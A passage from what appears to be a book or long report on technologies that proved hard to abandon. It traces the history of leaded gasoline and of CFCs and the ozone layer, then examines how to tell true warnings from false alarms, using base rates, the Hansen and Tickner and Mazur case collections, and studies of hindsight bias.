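The promised fuel savings never appeared. American vehicles averaged about 14 miles per gallon in 1923 and about 12 in 1973. Better fuel allowed more efficient engines, but carmakers and their customers used the gain for heavier and faster cars.

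### What 252 men could show

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of experts, who were to report by January. At the request of Grace Burnham, who ran the Workers' Health Bureau, the labour group that Hayhurst had been advising, it added that only public money should pay for the investigation. The study compared 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Exposure | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Leaded gasoline, for about two years | 77 |
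| Drivers | Ordinary gasoline | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers | Leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers | Ordinary gasoline | 21 |
| Workers in two factories | Heavy lead dust | 61 |

The investigators checked the men for symptoms of poisoning, lead in their waste and damaged red blood cells. They found some stored lead in men who worked with the fuel, and some blood damage, but no clear case of lead poisoning. In January 1926, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the states regulated the fuel properly.

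The study covered 134 exposed men, too few to reliably detect a low rate of poisoning. If one such worker in a hundred had developed recognisable poisoning within two years, a group that size would still have had about a one in four chance of containing no case. Burnham had counted some 760,000 drivers, garage labourers and station attendants in the country, so that rate would have meant about 7,600 poisoned workers. The tests for lead in the body were more sensitive, and they did find something.

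The larger weakness was that leaded gasoline had only 1% of the market when the committee studied it. The committee could examine men who handled the fuel, but there was no city in which every car burned it. The committee did not study children. To estimate how much lead people would breathe in the street, one member relied on an Ethyl laboratory test, which assumed that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine because it had not turned up in the exhaust. When independent researchers measured street air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than he had estimated.

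Howell and colleagues knew most of this. They wrote that they had studied few men for a short time, and that if use became widespread, "conditions may arise very different from those studied by us". They warned that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might eventually cause chronic disease. They said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Congress to pay for it. Anyone who read the report in 1926 could therefore learn why the evidence was weak and what research would settle the matter. But the headline finding let Ethyl resume sales, and Congress never paid for the research.

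### One laboratory for forty years

The follow-up research went to Robert Kehoe, a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical director. He said the work should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", with the Public Health Service supervising, because the committee had found no immediate danger. His laboratory did most of the research on lead and health from the 1920s to the 1960s, which is why Genus and Stirling call the problem of the unchecked expert the "Kehoe" problem.

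His central idea grew out of a puzzle he had reported at the 1925 conference. He had needed a comparison group of men with no exposure to leaded gasoline, so he hired some through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where Ethyl had never sold it. The first ten he tested all had lead in their urine and stools. David Edsall of Harvard said there must have been a technical error and the results would have to be set aside. Aub reported that 19 of 26 amputated limbs he had analysed had no lead in the bone, and that most of the patients whose bones did contain lead had had some earlier exposure.

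Kehoe argued that lead in the body was natural, that people had always taken it in with food and water, that the body got rid of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used those figures for decades, and the American limits for workers were based on them until 1980. On this view, it was normal for people throughout a city to have lead in their blood, and a survey that found this would not be evidence of harm.

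An industry can benefit from research it pays for without falsifying anything. Kehoe's measurements in Columbus may well have been accurate, since ordinary Americans did have lead in their bodies. The error was treating a polluted population as the baseline, and because almost no other laboratory worked in the field, nobody was likely to correct it. Meanwhile, cars changed as Kettering had planned. The average compression ratio of new American cars, which measures how tightly the engine squeezes the fuel, rose from a little over 4 in the mid-1920s to more than 9 in the late 1960s. By the 1930s, about nine-tenths of American gasoline contained lead.

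The government had another chance to investigate in 1959, when Ethyl asked to raise the maximum dose by a third. The Public Health Service's advisers regretted that nobody had done the studies recommended in 1926, but they allowed the increase because they had no evidence of harm.

### How the way out reopened

The correction came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the earth, he kept finding too much of it, because lead from the air, clothing and his own hair was contaminating his samples. He had to build an unusually clean laboratory. When he turned to lead in the environment, he could see that other scientists had been mistaking contamination for natural levels. In 1965 he published an estimate that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its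 natural amount of lead. He attacked Kehoe's threshold as an opinion "unsupported by any evidence".

Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal. He thought Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966, where Kehoe maintained that his results were definitive. Patterson lost research funding, and an oil-industry member of his university's board pressed for his dismissal, but later measurements of polar ice and ocean sediment supported his conclusions. He could make the discovery because his instruments, training and original question were independent of the lead industry's view of the subject.

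Carmakers did more than Patterson to change the fuel, although he changed what scientists believed. General Motors and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl in 1962, so General Motors no longer earned anything from lead. It had to meet new federal limits on exhaust from 1975, and the best available device for that was the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust by passing it over a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal. Lead coats the metal and ruins it. According to the 1970 newspaper report *Cleaner Air: Unleaded petrol in America*, carmakers said they could not meet the standards if drivers went on using leaded fuel, and General Motors announced that all its 1971 models would run on unleaded. The White House wanted a tax of about 2.3 cents a gallon on leaded fuel, because otherwise drivers would keep buying whatever was cheaper, but Congress did not pass it.

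From 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required larger filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline, and it began to limit the lead in other gasoline. Ethyl sued and lost on appeal in 1976. Kovarik found that none of the lawyers in that litigation had known about the controversy of the 1920s, although the warnings of Clark, Henderson and the 1926 committee were in print or in government files.

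Reducing lead in gasoline also produced the evidence that the 1926 committee had asked for. Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by 37%, closely following the fall in gasoline lead. Researchers learned much more from these four years of partial withdrawal than from fifty years of use, because the withdrawal gave them a less exposed population for comparison, which Kehoe had looked for in Columbus.

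In 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded fuel to 0.1 gram, effective the following January. It estimated that the change would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986, or roughly half a cent per gallon of gasoline sold in the country. Drivers would save about $900 million on maintenance alone, because lead fouled spark plugs and corroded exhaust systems. Refiners could also trade their lead allowances, so those who could replace lead cheaply did so first. Kovarik counts 1986 as the end of the American market for leaded gasoline, though a formal ban for road vehicles came only in 1996.

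The low cost of moving away from leaded gasoline in 1985 does not show that it would have been equally cheap in 1970. By 1985 most drivers had cars from 1975 or later, which already needed unleaded fuel. A sudden ban in 1970 would have left tens of millions of high-compression cars knocking. The government instead let the old cars wear out, which took about fifteen years.

The catalytic converter seems to have determined how quickly the United States gave up leaded gasoline. A government could act on health evidence without it, as West Germany did when it cut lead to 0.15 grams per litre in 1976, long before its cars had converters. But most of Europe adopted converters later than the United States and kept leaded fuel for longer, and the European Union did not ban it until 2000.

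Poorer countries took longer still. In 2002, 117 countries still sold leaded gasoline, and the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign to end its use. In 2010 Innospec, the main remaining maker of the additive, admitted bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel because their high-compression engines need it, much as Henderson expected car engines would.

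### The lead that stayed

Drivers could stop using leaded fuel, but removing the lead it left behind is much harder. Lead does not break down, so it stayed in the soil beside busy roads. By the time Rosner and Markowitz wrote their history, researchers had linked the lead in city soil to the lead in children's blood. A city can dig out or cover a contaminated garden, but it cannot do that for every street. Researchers who analysed London's air between 2014 and 2018, more than fourteen years after Britain's ban, attributed 32% to 43% of the lead in its dust to gasoline.

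Lead exposure in people is even harder to undo. The body can store lead in bone for decades, and exposure in childhood can permanently affect the brain. A 2022 study led by the sociologist Michael McFarland estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful amounts of lead in their blood as young children, mostly because of leaded gasoline. The exact number depends on how the researchers reconstructed exposure before national measurements began, but any plausible figure would be in the many millions. The phaseout of the 1970s and 1980s was cheap, but it came too late for most of these people.

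### The last cheap exit

The last easy chance to abandon leaded gasoline came between 5 May 1925, when Ethyl suspended sales, and 1926, when the fuel returned to the market. It then had about 1% of the market, and every ordinary car ran without it. Ethyl and its suppliers would have lost their plants, and drivers would have waited longer for high-compression engines while refiners improved ordinary gasoline or built up the supply of alcohol. Drivers had already gone without the fuel for some months, when nobody could buy it.

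Governments had a case for waiting even though none had proof that leaded gasoline was harmful. If a ban had turned out to be a mistake, they could have lifted it within a few years, and the fuel would have been delayed. If the fuel turned out to be harmful after it had spread, they would have to replace a fleet of cars and could not recover the lead already released. Touart, the hospital director who wanted the fuel withheld until someone had shown it was safe, was in effect arguing this.

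Abandoning leaded gasoline became much more expensive during the 1930s, when nearly all gasoline contained lead and carmakers could count on it. After that, a government that wanted to get rid of lead would have had to change the design of new cars and wait ten to fifteen years for the old ones to go. The United States did this after 1970, at modest cost. Engine design therefore explains why the phase-out took so long once it began, but the lack of independent evidence matters more in explaining why it began forty years late. Nobody would spend even a modest sum to avoid a harm when the only laboratory measuring it reported that there was none.

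## Damage that builds up: CFCs and the ozone layer

Industrial countries stopped making almost all CFCs within about eight years of agreeing to cut them, but the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not recover until the 2060s. The technology was fairly easy to replace. The harm was much harder to reverse, because CFCs leave the air far more slowly than people had been adding them. The lead that cars left in city soil is a similar problem, but a gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so one equation describes it well:

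change in concentration in a year = emissions − concentration ÷ lifetime

Emissions here mean the amount by which a year's releases raise the concentration. A gas's lifetime is the average time a molecule of it stays in the air. Each year the atmosphere removes a fixed fraction of the gas it holds, about 1% for a gas with a lifetime of 100 years. CFC-12, the main refrigerant, has roughly that lifetime. CFC-11, which was used in spray cans and foams, lasts about half as long.

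If emissions stop completely, the concentration after *t* years is the starting level multiplied by e^(−*t*/lifetime). For a gas with a 100-year lifetime, about 61% remains after 50 years and 37% after a century.

The concentration of a long-lived gas can keep rising even when emissions stay constant. Suppose the air contains 100 units of a gas with an average lifetime of 100 years, and people release 5 units a year. In the first year, the atmosphere removes about 1 unit, so the concentration rises by about 4. If emissions stay the same, it keeps rising toward 500 units, the level at which removal would equal emissions.

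| What happens to emissions | Concentration now | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 5 units a year | 100 | 257 | 353 |
| Fall by half | 100 | 159 | 195 |
| Fall by 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop | 100 | 61 | 37 |

The EPA did this kind of calculation for CFCs in the 1980s and concluded that emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to hold the concentration steady. Delay lengthens the recovery for the same reason. If emissions of 5 units a year continue for ten more years and then stop, the concentration reaches 138 and takes another 32 years to get back to 100. Emissions also continue after production ends, because CFCs leak for years from existing refrigerators and foam, much as existing power stations go on emitting CO2.

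### Forty years without a sign of harm

Thomas Midgley, who had led the search for the lead additive, and two colleagues at General Motors first made CFC-12 as a refrigerant in 1928. Refrigerators of the time used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1930 Midgley breathed in the new gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, which showed that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

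He was right on both counts. The danger arose about 20 kilometres up, through chemical reactions nobody had yet described, so no safety test of the day could have revealed it. Nobody could measure the gas in outdoor air either until the British scientist James Lovelock invented a detector in 1957 that could pick up a few parts per trillion.

Lovelock took one of these detectors on a ship from Britain to Antarctica in 1971 and found CFC-11 all along the route. In his 1973 paper, he noted that the air seemed to hold about as much CFC-11 as industry had ever made. In terms of the equation, the atmosphere was removing almost none of it. Lovelock thought the gas would be useful for tracing winds and said it posed no conceivable hazard, a remark he later regretted. He had measured the build-up correctly, but whether it was harmful depended on what CFC-11 did in the atmosphere.

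### A prediction before any loss

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements and wondered what happened to the gas. He and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his laboratory, found nothing in the lower atmosphere that would break it down. It would therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off its chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂) and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland published the argument in June 1974 and estimated that the gases last 40 to 150 years.

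Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, and an early loss would have been hard to detect because the amount overhead changes with the weather. Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues (2026) identify the movement of air in the lower stratosphere as the main cause of variation within a year in *Stratospheric Ozone*. The prediction rested on laboratory chemistry, Lovelock's measurements and arithmetic, and anyone with the training could check it.

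It had a surprisingly quick effect. American shoppers began to avoid spray cans, and the household-products company S. C. Johnson said in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its own cans. Federal agencies then banned CFCs as a propellant in most spray cans, and manufacture of those cans ended in late 1978. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway brought in similar bans. Manufacturers mostly switched to butane and propane, which cost less than CFCs but burn easily.

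World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982. It was back at its 1974 level by 1987, because their use in refrigeration and foams grew and most other countries still allowed them in spray cans. Throughout those years emissions were several times what the atmosphere could remove, so the concentration kept rising.

The scientific case meanwhile seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. Its estimate fell to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984, as chemists corrected the reaction speeds in their models. A government official reading these reports in order had some reason to think that Molina and Rowland had raised a false or exaggerated alarm.

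### The hole, and the data that missed it

The models left out a process that was already destroying ozone over Antarctica, because nobody knew that it mattered. Clouds of ice and acid form in the very cold stratosphere there, and reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine from harmless forms into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

British scientists had measured ozone from the ground in Antarctica since 1957–58. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, spring ozone levels at two of their stations had been dropping since the mid-1970s. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported the loss in May 1985. At Halley station, the October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) to under 200.

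An American satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole planet since late 1978. According to RealClimate (2017), a blog run by climate scientists, NASA's software flagged suspiciously low values, and the team investigated a large increase in flags for October 1983. In the popular version of the story, the software threw the low readings away as errors. The team first suspected a faulty sensor, so they looked for a ground reading to compare. The only Antarctic data publicly available in real time came from the South Pole, where an instrument showed about 300 units. The British readings would have backed up the satellite, but they were not public.

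The South Pole instrument turned out to be wrong. Pawan Bhartia, one of the NASA team, told Hansen (2012) that by the time the British paper came out, his group had decided the low values were real and had submitted them to a conference. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had also reported unusually low spring values from another Antarctic station in 1984, but he had only one year of data and no trend. Three groups had therefore each held part of the signal for a year or more. Bhartia (2018) counts the discovery among the surprises in science and finance that happen more often than theories of chance predict. Once the team knew where to look, the satellite showed a hole covering 20 million square kilometres (UKRI, *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*).

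The last chance to prevent the ozone hole was probably in the mid-1970s. Scientists use 1980 as the reference year because the hole had not yet appeared. Air takes roughly five years to get from the ground to the stratosphere over Antarctica, so the chlorine there in 1980 came from gas released by about 1975. To keep chlorine from going much above that level, countries would have had to stop nearly all emissions almost as soon as Molina and Rowland published. Hardly anyone would have supported that on the evidence of the time. The products, however, were still easy to replace after a ten-year delay.

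### Were there no substitutes?

CFC makers argued from 1974 to 1986 that CFCs had no substitute for many uses. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed they endangered health. It funded work on alternatives in the late 1970s but cut it back around 1980, when estimates of the damage were falling and new regulation looked unlikely. The industry's lobbying group said that American equipment worth about $135 billion depended on CFCs.

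The claim was false for spray cans, as the 1978 ban had shown. It was true in a narrow sense for refrigerators and car air conditioners, because nobody had a gas that could go into existing machines at the same price. Chemists had known about the eventual replacement, HFC-134a, for decades, but no one had finished testing its toxicity, found a lubricant that worked with it or built a factory to make it. In 1986 Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC business, said that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise the alternatives, and that with the right incentives they could be on sale in about five years.

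Substitutes for CFCs thus came partly from the decision to stop using CFCs. A company will not build a factory for a refrigerant that costs several times as much as CFC-12 unless it expects governments to restrict CFC-12. *R*, the cost of leaving, therefore stayed high as long as firms expected *W*, the amount governments would pay, to stay low.

DuPont changed course abruptly in March 1988. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the science did not justify a dramatic cut in emissions. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had already fallen over the northern hemisphere, by more than the models had predicted. Nine days later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. It had its 1975 promise to keep, and it also stood to profit from a market for new refrigerants that few firms could make.

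Forecasts of the cost proved too high. The economist Hart Hodges collected several of them in 1997. In 1988 the EPA expected a 50% cut in CFCs over ten years to cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 it expected a complete phase-out by 1996 to cost $2.45 per kilogram. Carmakers had predicted that new air conditioners would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but the later estimate was $40 to $400. The EPA's figures are both forecasts, so they are weaker evidence than the carmakers' error. Some electronics firms saved money when they found that circuit boards did not need cleaning with CFCs. Most of the $135 billion of equipment ran until it wore out, on recycled gas or after a conversion.

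### The Montreal Protocol

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level and required it to be halved by the end of the 1990s. The EPA calculated that it would take an 85% cut just to stop their concentration in the atmosphere from rising. The negotiators also did not know what had caused the ozone hole, and Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that they had left it out of their discussions for that reason. When they signed, aircraft over Antarctica were still taking the measurements that would tie the hole to chlorine.

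The Montreal Protocol required its parties to review the controls regularly against new scientific assessments. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on listed chemicals for every member, without each country having to ratify the change. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer had little to gain by moving its factory to one of them.

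Since 1990 a fund has paid poorer countries for the extra cost of switching. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty's members, reports that they agreed in November 2026 on $695 million in funding for 2027–2029. It also reports that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

### Where a later exit would have led

Researchers have run "world avoided" simulations of the atmosphere to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. Paul Newman and colleagues published the best-known one in 2009. They used a model in which chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another, and assumed that unregulated production of ozone-depleting substances would grow by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. Skin-burning ultraviolet radiation in northern mid-latitude summers more than doubled by 2060.

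The simulated loss was not gradual everywhere. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then collapsed to near zero within five years, because the air had cooled enough for the kind of ozone-destroying chemistry seen over Antarctica to start there. Monitoring stations at the equator would have had almost no local warning.

Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) ran their model with the weather that actually occurred and found that, without the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) included the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants, which then take up less carbon. In their model, the world without the Protocol was about 2.5°C warmer by 2100 than the world with it. Of that, 1.7°C came from the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

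If production had grown by 3% a year, it would have reached about ten times its 1987 level by 2065. Hardly anyone believes that governments would have let that happen while the ozone layer thinned over large cities, so the figures for the 2060s describe a world in which nobody ever reacted. The study that stops in 2013 is a better guide to the effects of a delay of a few decades, because it assumes only that the warnings were ignored for a little longer than they were.

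### How the recovery is going

Chlorine over Antarctica peaked around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 ozone assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to their policies. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

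The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the layer is recovering. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributes to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. Newman estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger in the same weather if chlorine had been at its 2000 levels. The agency's scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century.

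Some of the remaining risk comes from people making CFCs again. In 2018 scientists monitoring the air found that CFC-11 was declining too slowly for production to have ended as reported, and others traced much of the extra emissions to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that ten years of such production would delay the closing of the hole by a few years, and much larger emissions could delay it by well over a decade.

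Some emissions are legal because the treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. Its drafters assumed that very little would escape. Reimann (2026) estimates the leakage at about 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in the reference case, and finds that it could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years. Detecting such emissions depends on having instruments in the right places. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations for the regions that lack them but could not agree on how to run them.

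### Why leaving worked

A few chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, so governments could control the supply without policing every owner of a refrigerator. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The same companies could make the replacements, which gave them a reason to stop opposing the treaty once they expected it to pass. The ozone hole was easy to show on a map, and people in rich countries feared the skin cancer that ultraviolet light causes. The treaty's members could also start with a weak agreement and strengthen it later.

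Having substitutes seems to have mattered more than seeing the damage. The United States acted on spray cans in 1978, before any ozone loss was visible, because a cheap substitute existed. It did almost nothing more about refrigerants and solvents until the hole appeared and manufacturers began work on alternatives. The treaty also made exceptions where substitutes were not ready. Asthma inhalers kept their CFCs for years after the phase-out while companies developed and tested other propellants, and airliners still carry fire extinguishers filled with recycled halon, a related gas that destroys ozone, because replacing it has been difficult. HFCs, one group of substitutes, do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, so the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to cut them as well.

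Some scholars think the case was too easy to teach much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that the United States had an overwhelming reason to act whatever other countries did. He cited EPA estimates that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of almost $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. Cutting CFCs without any other country would still have brought it about $1.4 trillion. No government faces figures like these for fossil fuels, because most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to others and the energy supply of its whole economy is at stake. By contrast, *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) calls the treaty proof that people can organise to protect a global commons and recommends its methods for other environmental limits.

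Sunstein is right about the incentives, but the decision looked much harder to the people making it in 1980. Estimates of the damage were shrinking, a large stock of equipment relied on CFCs, and the industry said it had no alternatives. The EPA's figures date from after the ozone hole was discovered, and the substitutes became cheap only after governments had committed themselves.

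## How to tell a true warning from a false alarm

Henderson's prediction about leaded gasoline and Molina and Rowland's about CFCs are famous partly because they came true. Famous cases are a poor guide to how much to trust a new warning, because they leave out the warnings that proved wrong and the harmful technologies that nobody warned about.

Suppose that 1 in 10 new technologies proves harmful and hard to leave, and that people raise warnings about 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Among 1,000 technologies, the result would be:

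| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and hard to leave | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All others | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Of the 360 warnings, 90 would be right, or one in four. People would seldom fail to warn about a bad technology, but the other technologies are nine times as common, so most warnings would be about those. An official could be more confident when nobody had raised a warning, since only 10 of those 640 technologies, or 1.6%, would turn out badly.

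Catching every bad technology would raise the share of warnings that are true only from 25% to 27%, while cutting the rate of mistaken warnings from 30% to 10% would raise it to 50%. With the original error rates, a second warning about the same technology would also raise the chance that it is bad to 50%, and a third to 75%, but only if each warning was reached independently. Ten newspapers that repeat one laboratory's finding add no evidence. Repeating a reassurance adds none either, as when doctors repeated Kehoe's threshold for lead for decades.

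A warning with a 25% chance of being right can still be a good reason to act. If being stuck with the harm would cost $100 million, the warning justifies paying up to $25 million (*W*) to avoid it. Leaving makes sense while its cost, *R*, is below *W*. If a government waits until the harm is certain, *W* rises to $100 million, but by then *R* may be even higher.

### Counting false alarms

Error rates for warnings are hard to find because most collections of old warnings contain only one kind of error. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) cover hazards that people could have acted on sooner. In all 14 case studies in the first volume, warnings existed and nobody took preventive action, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The preface to that volume, quoted in the European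 Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, concluded that a lack of political will seemed even more important than a lack of trusted information. Such a collection can support that conclusion about ignored warnings, but it cannot show how often warnings are right.

The editors of the first volume had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner therefore collected 88 cases that other writers, many of them critics of regulation, had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

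| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| People raised an alarm but no government regulated | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
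| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics had listed both the ozone layer and global warming as false alarms, so the label is often wrong. But Hansen and Tickner were counting mistaken regulations, and mistaken warnings are more common. Several of the 11 unregulated alarms were wrong, such as the one about vaccines and autism. Adding all 11 to the four mistaken regulations gives at most 15 false alarms, against 28 real risks. At least one of the 11 was a real danger, because the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women.

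The 32 undecided cases could turn out to be either real risks or false alarms. Showing that something is safe takes much more evidence than raising a doubt about it. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Some false alarms may therefore stay undecided indefinitely. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but a list chosen by critics of regulation can't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between".

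One of the four clear false alarms was as well founded as many true ones. In early 1976 a new strain of influenza, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of epidemics pointed to the following year. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. The epidemic never came, and after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, officials suspended the programme because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in one recipient in 100,000 to 200,000.

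Some evidence against the warning was available in time. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and none became seriously ill. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, which would have kept mass vaccination possible at much lower cost. The director of the disease-control agency and some colleagues rejected the idea during a break in a meeting because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

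### What the true warnings had in common

Some true warnings may look different from the start. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who examined 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had picked the cases by 1977, before many of the outcomes were clear, so this sample is less slanted than the other two. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not. That share is well above the 25% in the invented example, but the sample includes only warnings that became national controversies, and many weak ones would have disappeared before then.

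Warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true when the news was not already full of other scares. The amount of publicity a warning got made no difference to whether it was true.

Mazur's rule would have picked out Molina and Rowland, two university chemists who published in a journal. It would have done worse in the 1920s. Clark, who gave the earliest warning about lead, was a government chemist, while the reassuring study came from a federal research bureau whose results Ethyl could veto. Anyone using the rule needs to ask who paid for the research. Mazur pointed to an exception, the biologist Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer and citizen when newspapers were full of other health scares.

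All these lists concern warnings of harm. Nobody seems to have made a comparable list of warnings that a technology would become hard to abandon, and the few such warnings in the earlier cases have a mixed record. The Gauge Commission and Henderson were right, but the committee that expected the internet's protocols to lose was wrong about which protocols users would get stuck with.

### Technologies that stalled

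Forecasters have also wrongly judged technologies to be unstoppable. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104.

Most of the decline came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although many people blame the shortfall on the fear that followed it. In September 1974, utilities had 191 plants planned, on order or under construction, and had delayed 57 of them by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. They ordered only 11 more reactors between 1975 and 1978. Hansen and Tickner, drawing on the historian J. Samuel Walker, attribute the decline mainly to high interest rates, rising construction costs and demand for electricity that grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

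The risk analyst John Graham argued that excessive caution about nuclear power had left the United States deeply dependent on fossil fuels. If so, giving up one technology strengthened the lock-in of another, and the false alarm was hard to correct. The dates of the reactor cancellations count against his explanation of why nuclear power stalled, but they don't weaken his point about the consequences, because coal and gas supplied much of the electricity that the reactors that were never built would have generated.

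The shift to supersonic airliners stalled more completely. In the 1960s Boeing designed the 747 to be able to carry freight because it expected faster aircraft to take over the passengers. Airlines took out more than 70 options to buy Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner. But Congress stopped paying for Boeing's own supersonic airliner in 1971, governments restricted supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and fuel became expensive. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last flew in 2003. Airlines could cancel an option at little cost, so counting options misled observers much as counting promises to support OSI did.

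### Recognising historic moments

Even careful readers of old documents tend to overestimate how clear the warnings were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that being told an outcome makes it seem more probable, whether or not it is true. He gave people a short account of an 1814 war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were not told how it ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34%. Those who were told that the British had won, and were asked to judge as if they did not know, put it at 57%. People told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those told nothing.

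In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. The students tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

A fair test therefore has to use judgments that people recorded at the time. In 2019 the historian Matthew Connelly, the sociologist Duncan Watts and colleagues ran such a test on about 1.95 million cables that American diplomats sent from 1973 to 1979. Government historians later chose 1,723 of them for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers used 22 of the labels attached to each cable, such as its secrecy and urgency markings, to score how important it had seemed when it was sent. According to Scientific American, the highest-scoring cables were only four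 percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to appear in the official record.

They made their closest comparison with the cables from 1979, when the historians had chosen 168 of about 321,700. They also trained a computer model on the text and labels of the cables from earlier years.

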